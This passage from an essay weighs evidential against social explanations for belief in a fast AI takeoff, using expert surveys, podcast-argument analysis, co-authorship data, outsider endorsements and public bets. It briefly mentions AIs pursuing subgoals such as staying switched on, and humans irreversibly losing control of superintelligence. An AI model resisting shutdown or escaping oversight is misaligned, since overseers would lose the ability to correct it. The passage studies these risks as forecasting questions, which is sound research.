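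For someone like the last of these, the question about peers is a proxy for all the other cruxes. A treaty, a breakthrough in safety research or a reassuring series of tests could each lower her friends' estimates, so if she learned that they had fallen, she could infer that something of the kind had probably happened. This alone could make the question more informative than a narrow one about a single test.

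We could separate these people by asking Carla to imagine that the treaties, research and test results have turned out exactly as she expected, but her friends have halved their estimates anyway. If she would stay at 0.20, she was using her friends' estimates only as a sign of what the news would be. If she would still fall to 0.11, she gives weight to the friends themselves, and we would still need to find out whether she respects their reasoning or wants their approval. We could also ask how she would react if the skeptics raised their estimates tenfold. Only remarkable news could do that, so a person who cares about evidence should take it very seriously, while a person who cares about belonging has less reason to.

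As it stands, the finding does little to distinguish the social explanation from the evidential one. If the probability of seeing it were 0.9 in a group that believes for social reasons and 0.8 in a group that believes for evidential reasons, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1. An observer who started with even odds would then give the social explanation a probability of 0.53.

Even reasonable deference can delay a group's response to evidence when everyone defers. If each of eleven believers waits to see whether the other ten will change their minds, they may all keep their belief after news that would have persuaded each of them separately. Once one changes their mind, the rest may follow within days. To an observer, this would look just like conformity, even though none of them wanted the others' approval.

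### The reasons that people give in public

Adversarial collaborations need willing opponents and months of work. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead used interviews from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about the effects of AI and the premises behind each conclusion. A third model compared their results with the source and made the final decision.

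The models sorted premises into five types: claims about current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions, and value judgements. They then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

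| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts together account for about two thirds of the root disagreements, a much larger share than they had of the discussion. Guests often mentioned current facts but seldom disagreed about them. Few of the root disagreements were about values, since both sides regard extinction as a disaster. The rest were about definitions.

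Takeoff speed underlies much of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, the pair that Koçak and colleagues examine most closely. LeCun thinks that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that people will develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. He expects personal AI assistants to screen out manipulative messages, much as spam filters do. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software with no faults for a century or more, and he says an existential failure allows no second attempt. In the models' analysis, several of the two men's differences depend on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace. If LeCun and Yampolskiy settled that question, four other disagreements would disappear too, but they would still disagree about whether other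 AI systems could help people recover from a failure.

The pattern fits the evidential explanation a little better than the social one. People who hold a belief out of loyalty often deny facts that suit the other side, and these guests mostly didn't. Koçak and colleagues note that theories tracing disagreement to culture or moral values would not predict this distribution, and that FRI's adversarial collaboration produced a similar picture using a completely different method.

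But loyalty could also influence causal claims and forecasts most easily, because nobody can yet show that a forecast for 2060 is wrong. A podcast guest can accept every published fact and still choose the forecast that pleases his colleagues, just as the two analysts of returns on AI research could choose different exponents. Guests also speak to a large audience, so we should expect them to offer respectable reasons whatever their motives. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the reasoning speakers expressed, which may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions, and they make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do.

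One weakness of this method is that the models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76 percent of the conclusions in the corpus. Speakers left values unstated most often, so the small share for values depends partly on how well the models guessed. Human coders checked a sample of the extracted arguments. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, with averages of 5.85 and 5.47. The optimists' chains of reasoning on this podcast were nearly as long as the pessimists', although FRI's skeptics had complained about long chains.

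### What AI researchers know about the case for danger

Many machine-learning researchers have spent less than an hour on the arguments. In March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, gave them standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which draws on these interviews, the researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical material written by and for machine-learning researchers.

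Both explanations can account for that preference. Researchers may trust members of their own profession and distrust outsiders, which is one feature of an echo chamber. They may also prefer technical writing because they can check it more easily than a philosophical argument about machines that don't exist. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving all the researchers the same technical text, but telling some that a well-known engineer wrote it and others that a philosopher did.

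Severin Field, who wrote the 2025 paper, used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews. The objections were about AI rather than the people who fear it. For example, interviewees said that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, that future AIs will be tools without goals, or that we can always turn them off. Field then turned the most common objections into nine statements and asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed.

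The experts who knew the safety literature better tended to be more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence (the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on) tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The link looks stronger in a comparison of percentages. Of those who knew scalable oversight well (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

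Field suggests that much skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. In the terms of the social explanation, the skeptics would then be the isolated group. In the body of the paper, 21 percent of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. At least 37 percent therefore knew something about it. The abstract overstates the unfamiliarity when it reports that only 21 percent had heard of the idea.

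It is also unclear whether knowing the terms leads experts to reject the idea of an easy off switch or the reverse. This is especially true of safety researchers, who were about 9 percent of the sample. They know the terms and reject the idea, but existing concerns about AI may have led them to the field, where they learned the terms. Suppose 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well and 4 of them (15 percent) agreed about the off switch. If 9 of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those 9 agreed, the rate among the remaining 17 would be 24 percent, and the gap with the other experts would shrink from 26 points to 17.

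Familiarity with the four terms on Field's list may reflect whom respondents spend time with as well as what they know. One of the terms was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if we knew more and had thought longer. Someone who knows that phrase has probably spent time on LessWrong or with people who have. Field did not ask whether respondents were familiar with the case against danger, such as Thorstad's work on diminishing returns. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts, so a skeptic could reverse the argument and claim that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

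Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. The first was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the second was a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The third was an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of technology in general. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants became very slightly more worried after reading, but Field found no significant effect. They liked Russell's text best, though it differed from the others in content as well as author.

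If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of skepticism, we might expect Russell or Aschenbrenner to have changed people's views more than a magazine did. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got far enough to answer the questions after it, about 22 for each text. With so few people, only a large effect would have been detectable. Some written comments suggest that people rejected the texts for reasons of their own. One person objected that if trends continued, Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the Planck length, the smallest length meaningful in physics.

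About 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field contacted responded, and people interested in AI safety may have been the most willing to do so. Field sent the survey mainly to authors from a large machine-learning conference, while most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that supported the work. The correlation somewhat supports the idea that skeptics are isolated, but the experiment slightly supports the opposite view, so together they do little to settle the question.

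### Newcomers at a public talk

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after Soares's talk at Harvard. They asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. This was a move of one step among the seven ranges people could choose from, and the average rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

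The people who knew least about the subject moved most.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The newcomers moved further than the experts, who had followed the subject for years. The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so the experts didn't move less because they were already near the top of the scale. The pattern fits people who respond to arguments, because a new argument may give you a reason to move, while one you have heard many times does not. It fits signalling in a community less well, because the newcomers answered anonymously and had little standing among believers to protect.

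The isolation explanation also predicts this, because newcomers may move towards a skilled advocate's view and then back once they have read his critics. They did hear Kestin's objections, including the suggestion that language models may understand human values better because they learned from human writing. But Soares also co-wrote the study, which had no control group, and people with no opinion of their own could be the most likely to agree with a guest out of politeness.

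Kestin and Soares interpret a rise in confidence as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. People whose estimates changed also tended to become more confident, and newcomers gained the most confidence. But a rise in confidence doesn't show whether the arguments were good or just one-sided, because both kinds make people more confident. One might even expect an hour's introduction to a hard subject to leave a careful person less certain about it.

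The results also differ from Field's, in which experts who knew more about AI safety were more worried. In the Harvard audience, familiarity with AI safety had no significant connection with concern before the event, and afterwards the people who knew more gave lower estimates. This may be because the two groups were selected differently. A machine-learning researcher who reads about AI safety is often already worried, whereas almost everyone who attends a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has some interest in the danger, whether or not they have read much about it.

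Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation. It would be more informative to have the newcomers read some of Soares's critics and answer the same question again after six months. We would then learn whether the evening's arguments had persuaded them on the merits or only because they heard those arguments first.

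## Are believers isolated, and has the belief spread beyond them?

If isolation explains belief in a hard takeoff, believers should seldom meet informed critics, and outsiders who study the argument should mostly reject it.

### Who works with whom

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They give the example of an imaginary student who gets her ideas about AI, her reason for choosing a career in it and her spare-time reading from this one community. She joins a campus society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers online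 forums about AI. She then takes a job building language models and, in her spare time, reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

This is a plausible way for a bubble to form, but we can't tell from the account how many critics the student also meets. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities aside, so they can't show that this one is unusually closed. Economics students, for example, also join a society, read the set textbooks and take career advice from professors. Ahmed and colleagues' own paper appeared in a special issue alongside essays on debunking robot rights and on the promise of an AI utopia. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a complaint from the issue that a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. People who believe this also have a reason to discount the mainstream.

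Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared the AI safety and AI ethics research communities in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. AI ethics researchers study present harms such as biased decisions, and some of them object that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among researchers who had written at least two of these 6,442 papers.

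Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent. Overall, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. This is higher than either group's rate because a collaboration between the two fields lowers both groups' rates but is counted only once in the total.

The skeptics' side of this network is therefore nearly as closed as the other. It may even be slightly more closed, because safety researchers had more collaborations in total and so would work with one another more often by chance. The published rates imply that random pairing would give in-group rates of about 38 percent for safety researchers and 29 percent for ethics researchers. The actual rates are about 35 and 39 points higher, respectively.

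Roytburg and Miller also call contact between the fields fragile, because 88 percent of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86 percent, so most of this concentration is what we would expect wherever a few people write many papers. Their data on distance are better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent in the shuffled network.

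Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of isolation, since people can read and argue with opponents without writing a paper together. The study's safety and ethics categories also match views on takeoff only loosely. A safety author may work on making image classifiers robust and have no opinion about an intelligence explosion, while an ethics author may expect one and still care more about present harms. The study also leaves out blogs and preprints, where much of the debate about takeoff has taken place. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its weaknesses.

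### Disagreement among people who read the same things

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote for many of the same readers and answered one another in detail, but only Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff. Reading the community's forums is therefore not enough to make someone hold that belief, and Hanson's standing in the community shows that membership doesn't require it.

The disagreement extends beyond famous people. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts about how human-level AI will play out. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. But the interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected, and thought outsiders would underestimate how divided the field is.

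All three debaters nevertheless assumed that machines could eventually surpass people and that the transition deserved years of thought. They might share those assumptions because they had read the same things, and people can disagree about a conclusion without questioning the premises they share. A less confident member might also adopt Yudkowsky's answer because she admires him, even though she has read Hanson's. The disagreement is good evidence that believers in a hard takeoff sometimes hear objections to it, but weak evidence about why they accept the premises the debaters share.

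How members treat outside critics also matters. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers, convened by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion. Hanson pressed Yudkowsky online about why this didn't trouble him. Yudkowsky replied that he had no evidence the panel had made more than a snap judgement, and that he would listen if its members laid out their reasons. He hadn't contacted them to ask. Hanson objected that if each side waited for the other to approach, they would never talk. Yudkowsky didn't show the blanket distrust of outsiders that defines an echo chamber. He said that Chalmers, an outsider, would have deserved a serious reply even if Chalmers had reached the opposite conclusion about takeoff. But waiting for critics to explain themselves can produce a bubble even without distrust.

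Christiano has since become more alarmed. In September 2026 he wrote that he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). This claim about timing and outcome doesn't show that he now agrees with Yudkowsky about speed, because a gradual takeoff that has already begun could be just as dangerous in the near term.

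### Outsiders who took the argument seriously

Chalmers was known for his work on consciousness when he published his analysis of the intelligence explosion in 2010. He wrote that the ideas had interested him since he was a student, before he first heard of the "singularity" in 1997. He said an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to think about them further. He split the argument into premises, allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive, and concluded that far more capable systems would follow unless something prevented them.

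The community prompted Chalmers to write, but the analysis was his own. His paper shows that a capable outsider could examine the argument and find it respectable, but not how most philosophers would react. The organisers presumably invited people likely to be interested, and a philosopher who found the idea silly had little reason to write a long paper about it.

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, changed their minds in 2023. Hinton told reporters he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His reasons were that language models contained far more knowledge than any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain, and that many copies of a model could share what each had learned. Bengio cited the unexpected abilities of ChatGPT and its successors. He had encountered the arguments about danger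 years earlier but given them little weight, and he wrote that it was hard to accept that his own field might threaten humanity.

Their accounts fit the evidential explanation well. The arguments had been available for years, and both men changed their minds soon after the systems improved. Neither needed the approval of rationalists, and the conclusion was unwelcome to them. But people don't always know what changed their minds, and by 2023 many of their colleagues and former students were worried too. Both men also spoke mainly about how soon AI would surpass people and how dangerous it would be. Hinton's point about copies is somewhat relevant to speed, because copying gives AI a way to learn that people lack, but it does not imply a takeoff lasting months.

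### What surveys of experts have asked

In September 2026, AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the details. In December 2024 the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

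Respondents estimated the date by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. That date has moved much closer.

| Survey round | Even chance of machines outdoing humans at every task |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

When respondents were asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the 2024 answer was 2098, 56 years later. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so many respondents probably didn't have a settled forecast, and we shouldn't read much into the exact years.

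The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent in 2023. Of all respondents, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance. If people who worry about AI were more willing to reply, this overstates concern in the field. But even if only a quarter of the researchers who didn't reply would have given 10 percent or more, the true share would be about 28 percent, which is still far too many to call a fringe. The survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading laboratories, who publish less at these venues than they used to.

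*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents and included a question about speed. According to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 53 percent considered an intelligence explosion at least 50 percent likely. The question was whether a feedback loop, once AI did most research and development, could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. An acceleration that took four years would count, although it would give society much more time to respond than a hard takeoff would. Even so, no other large survey has come closer to asking about a hard takeoff, and the result shows that researchers outside the rationalist community commonly take a feedback loop seriously.

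Other surveys measure belief in a hard takeoff less directly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post, first reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected this after a critic pointed out that the experts had answered a different question. On average, they predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. An expert could give that answer while being certain that a large majority would choose another description. The scenario is also about timing, because it describes how far AI will have come by 2030.

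For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so they may have been thinking of events much less severe than human extinction.

A smaller survey, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, asked about self-improvement more directly. The publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 26 percent thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, another 21 percent expected this within two years, and 3 percent thought it would never happen. Fifty-two percent thought human-level AI needed a fundamental breakthrough. These answers concern when self-improvement will begin, and a respondent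 who thinks it has already begun might expect it to remain slow.

### The paper of September 2026

Twenty-two authors published the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September 2026 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Hinton, Bengio, Horvitz, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

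The paper is mainly about speed. It defines an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. According to a summary on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), preliminary evidence suggests that automated research could accelerate progress radically, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. The paper doesn't predict that this will happen. According to InfoCom, it lists hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns as things that could slow or prevent it. The paper cites some experts who think full automation could come within a few years. It also warns that humans might irreversibly lose control, but the GovAI summary gives no probability.

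The Chinese journalist 董 reports the Hinton paper's calculation in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. The paper cites historical data from three areas of AI research, with central estimates of *r*, the return on research effort, between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research and returns stayed at that level, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

This falls between a slow takeoff and a hard one. If the pace rose by the same percentage every month, those 18 months would contain nearly six years of progress at the starting pace. The growth model doesn't show whether that is enough to go from human-level research to superintelligence, and the estimates of *r* are of the kind Ho and Whitfill considered too weak to settle the matter. A reader can accept the whole calculation and still doubt that a takeoff would finish within months.

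The table shows these people's conclusions and the surveys' results for each of the four claims. A dash means the source gave no real answer.

| | Superintelligence is possible | It is near | Takeoff will be fast | The outcome will be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | Yes, barring obstacles | Within centuries | Soon after human-level AI, barring obstacles | — |
| Hinton and Bengio, 2023 | Yes | Much nearer than they had thought | — | A serious risk |
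| AI Impacts, 2023 and 2024 rounds | — | 2042 or 2098 | 53% gave at least even odds to a weaker claim | Median 10% |
| LEAP panel | — | Some expect rapid progress by 2030 | — | — |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Full automation of AI research perhaps within a few years | Possible but uncertain | A risk, with no probability given |

Many outsiders now accept that superintelligence is possible and may be fairly near, and that the risk of disaster is more than remote. Far fewer have endorsed a hard takeoff as defined here, and the most prominent endorsement so far is only a call for governments to prepare for something close to one.

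### Whether agreement outside the group is independent

A critic can reply that believers carried the belief into new institutions. The political scientist Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, traces concern about existential risk from Vinge's 1993 essay to Yudkowsky and the rationalists, and from them to the founders of OpenAI, who set it up as a non-profit so that it wouldn't ignore the danger. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI had come to care too much about the opportunities. Ahmed and colleagues also point to money, especially the large sums that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed to effective altruist causes in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt. So a laboratory's chief scientist who warns of an intelligence explosion may be repeating an idea on which others founded the laboratory.

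Interviews with AI researchers provide some support for this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but views on how AI might get there differed by employer. Most researchers at the leading laboratories saw a clear route to automating AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. All the interviewees at the laboratories described regular internal discussion of self-improvement, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Participants also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the laboratories, which would produce the same difference between employers even if nobody changed their mind after arriving.

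The academics described pressure in the opposite direction. One said that a researcher who raised an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that skepticism is part of academic culture and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A laboratory researcher thought that academics might lose funding for discussing the subject. Academics' doubts are therefore no more independent of their surroundings than laboratory researchers' confidence is.

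Laboratory staff's earlier access to new systems may also explain part of the difference. One former employee said that people inside the laboratories remember what the systems could do two and four years ago, and the failed arguments that progress would stop. Former employees can help separate the effect of evidence from that of culture, because they have seen much of the same evidence as current staff but no longer work with them. The four former employees interviewed by Field and colleagues had mixed views on the path to automation. This suggests that culture or selection explains part of current staff's confidence, but four is a small sample, and some may have left because they already disagreed.

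The sample has other weaknesses. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme. The problem is worse in a set of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that twelve current and former laboratory employees took part, and Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about half, and another at 10 percent or more. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

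The September 2026 paper has similar ties. According to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the paper appeared in a working paper series of GovAI and a Cambridge group, CASP, and at least four of its authors work at one or the other. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote Forethought's 2025 report on the same question, are also authors, and at least four others list an AI company as an affiliation. But the authors also include Andrew Barto, who helped invent reinforcement learning long before the rationalist community existed, and Horvitz, who convened the skeptical panel of 2009. Their signatures are stronger evidence than Davidson's that the belief has spread, though we can't tell from a signature how closely each author checked the calculation. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun, who is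 often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, did not take part.

A standard statistical formula gives a rough idea of how much shared influences weaken a group's agreement as evidence. Suppose *n* people make equally noisy estimates, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

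If the 22 authors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, their agreement is as informative as that of about three independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, a survey of 1,580 researchers is as informative as a survey of about ten independent people. Nobody has measured these correlations, but the formula shows why adding signatures from the same circle soon adds almost no evidence. The same applies to a thousand skeptical academics who learned the same lesson from AI's past disappointments.

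If funding and recruitment spread the belief, as the critic argues, concern should have grown steadily as the movement did. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date of advanced AI moved only two years closer between 2016 and 2022, while effective altruists were putting a great deal of money and effort into AI safety. It moved twelve years closer in the next year, just after ChatGPT appeared. That timing fits a response to new systems better than a response to field-building, though publicity about ChatGPT could have had a similar effect. These dates are for the arrival of advanced AI, so they don't show that opinions about takeoff speed changed for the same reason.

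### What independent agreement would look like

The acceptance of atoms in physics is a good model. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed amount of matter, based on the jittering of tiny particles in water, radioactivity, the blue of the sky and other phenomena. The estimates nearly agreed, and because the methods had few assumptions in common, they were very unlikely to all give nearly the same wrong number. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had long rejected atoms, gave up his opposition in 1909 and cited Perrin's experiments. The evidence was just as strong whether or not Perrin had first heard of atoms from people who believed in them.

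For a hard takeoff, the comparable evidence would be separate measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Economists with no funding from laboratories or effective altruists could run the randomised trial Cunningham and colleagues suggested, with access to a company's data and the right to publish whatever they found. Another team could estimate the speedup from public competitions or from the prices firms pay for computing power. If the estimates matched, it would be hard to attribute the conclusion to anyone's social circle, whether they supported belief in a hard takeoff by showing that each improvement was shortening the time to the next, or supported skepticism by showing that the gains were fading.

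Agreement from people in a different culture would also be stronger evidence than more agreement from California. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people who discuss an intelligence explosion with him on the social network Weibo don't think it is possible, and that Chinese AI companies care mainly about applications. If researchers at one of those companies automated much of their own work, found the same acceleration in their own records, and concluded that it would continue, their agreement would be informative because they would have had little to gain from believing it beforehand. Measurements showing that the feedback had stalled would be equally informative if they were published by engineers at Anthropic, where leaders take self-improvement seriously.

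## Do believers act and forecast as if they meant it?

If people profess belief in a hard takeoff mainly to please their friends, their conviction should weaken when it costs them money. If they believe it because of evidence, they should predict AI progress reasonably well and change their estimates when the evidence changes. People who sincerely believe it for social reasons could pass the money test more easily than the forecasting test, because a sincere believer can still be badly informed.

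### Bets on catastrophe and on growth

*Betting on bad futures* explains how people can bet on the end of the world, using a method that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The person who expects the disaster receives the money at once, since she wouldn't live to collect it afterwards, and pays back more than she received if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in January 2017. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI with the wrong goals has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

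Paying back double after 13 years amounts to borrowing at 5.5 percent a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at 3 percent above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200. The bank loan would also go unpaid if everyone died, so it would be the better deal however likely he thought extinction was. We therefore can't work out his probability from the bet. He was willing to go on record, but the stake was too small to test his conviction.

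Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples", but nobody else tried to make the same bet until Greg Colbourn did. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500 plus inflation if the world survives until 2030. Colbourn agreed later than Yudkowsky but has the same deadline, so he is paying a higher interest rate, which with six years left, for example, would be about 12 percent a year above inflation. In a separate bet, Colbourn's opponent paid 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. Colbourn intended that bet partly as a signal and wanted a sum large enough to show how serious he was. The fact that so few others have bet is weak evidence of insincerity, because a believer who wants to spend money before the end can usually borrow it elsewhere at a lower rate.

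Bets on economic growth are easier to interpret, since both sides can expect to be alive when they settle. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes one that Karnofsky wins, collecting $5,000, if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan himself will judge whether it plausibly has.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a much larger wager from August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. At these odds, each side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20 percent. But a dollar would be worth less to people who had become much richer. If explosive growth halved its value to them, MacAskill's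 side would need a probability of at least 33 percent to break even.

Ho put up $200,000, twice as much as the other four combined, so at least one skeptic is also willing to risk a large sum on being right. The bet is a closer test of takeoff speed than a bet on extinction, but growth of 15 percent could also occur during a takeoff that lasts for years.

### Careers, forgone pay and saving

Some believers have risked far more than a few hundred dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused. This suggests his belief was sincere, since people rarely risk so much for an opinion they privately doubt.

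Such an act shows sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. The followers of the American preacher Harold Camping expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. The economist Ned Augenblick and colleagues offered some of them a choice between money before that date and larger sums after it. Their choices showed that they believed the prediction. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100k that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that proves theorems as well as he does. *2025 in AI predictions* lists this forecast as false.

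Risking money can also be a signal to other people, and Kokotajlo became much better known after he left OpenAI. He therefore stood to lose less overall than the money he risked, though this doesn't mean that he left for the attention.

People's savings have the advantage that few others see them, but they are hard to use as a test because believers have reasons to save different amounts. Someone who expects extinction has less reason to save, and so does someone who expects AI to make everyone rich. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a third case, in which AI takes over the work and each household's share of the resulting income depends on how wealthy it was when AI arrived. People who expect this should save as much as they can beforehand. Even someone who thinks survival is unlikely may save, since the savings will matter only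 if people survive. Both low and high savings are therefore compatible with believing in a hard takeoff, and we can't draw a conclusion from either without knowing what kind of takeoff the person expects.

### Laboratories that warn and build

OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of concern about dangerous AI, yet they build some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. Critics reasonably ask why anyone who believed the warnings would keep building. There are at least three explanations.

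The leaders may issue warnings they don't believe in order to impress investors or legislators. They may put commercial interests first and sell the technology whether or not they believe it is dangerous. Or they may believe the warnings but reason that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build superintelligence first. Suppose a director thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if her most reckless competitor builds it first, and 15 percent if her own company does. By her estimates, staying in the race lowers the risk, even though 15 percent still horrifies her. This reasoning is also very convenient for her, because her shareholders want the company to continue.

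All three explanations predict that a laboratory will both warn about AI and build it, so observing both gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between any two of them. The explanations make different predictions about what the laboratory's leaders would do in other situations.

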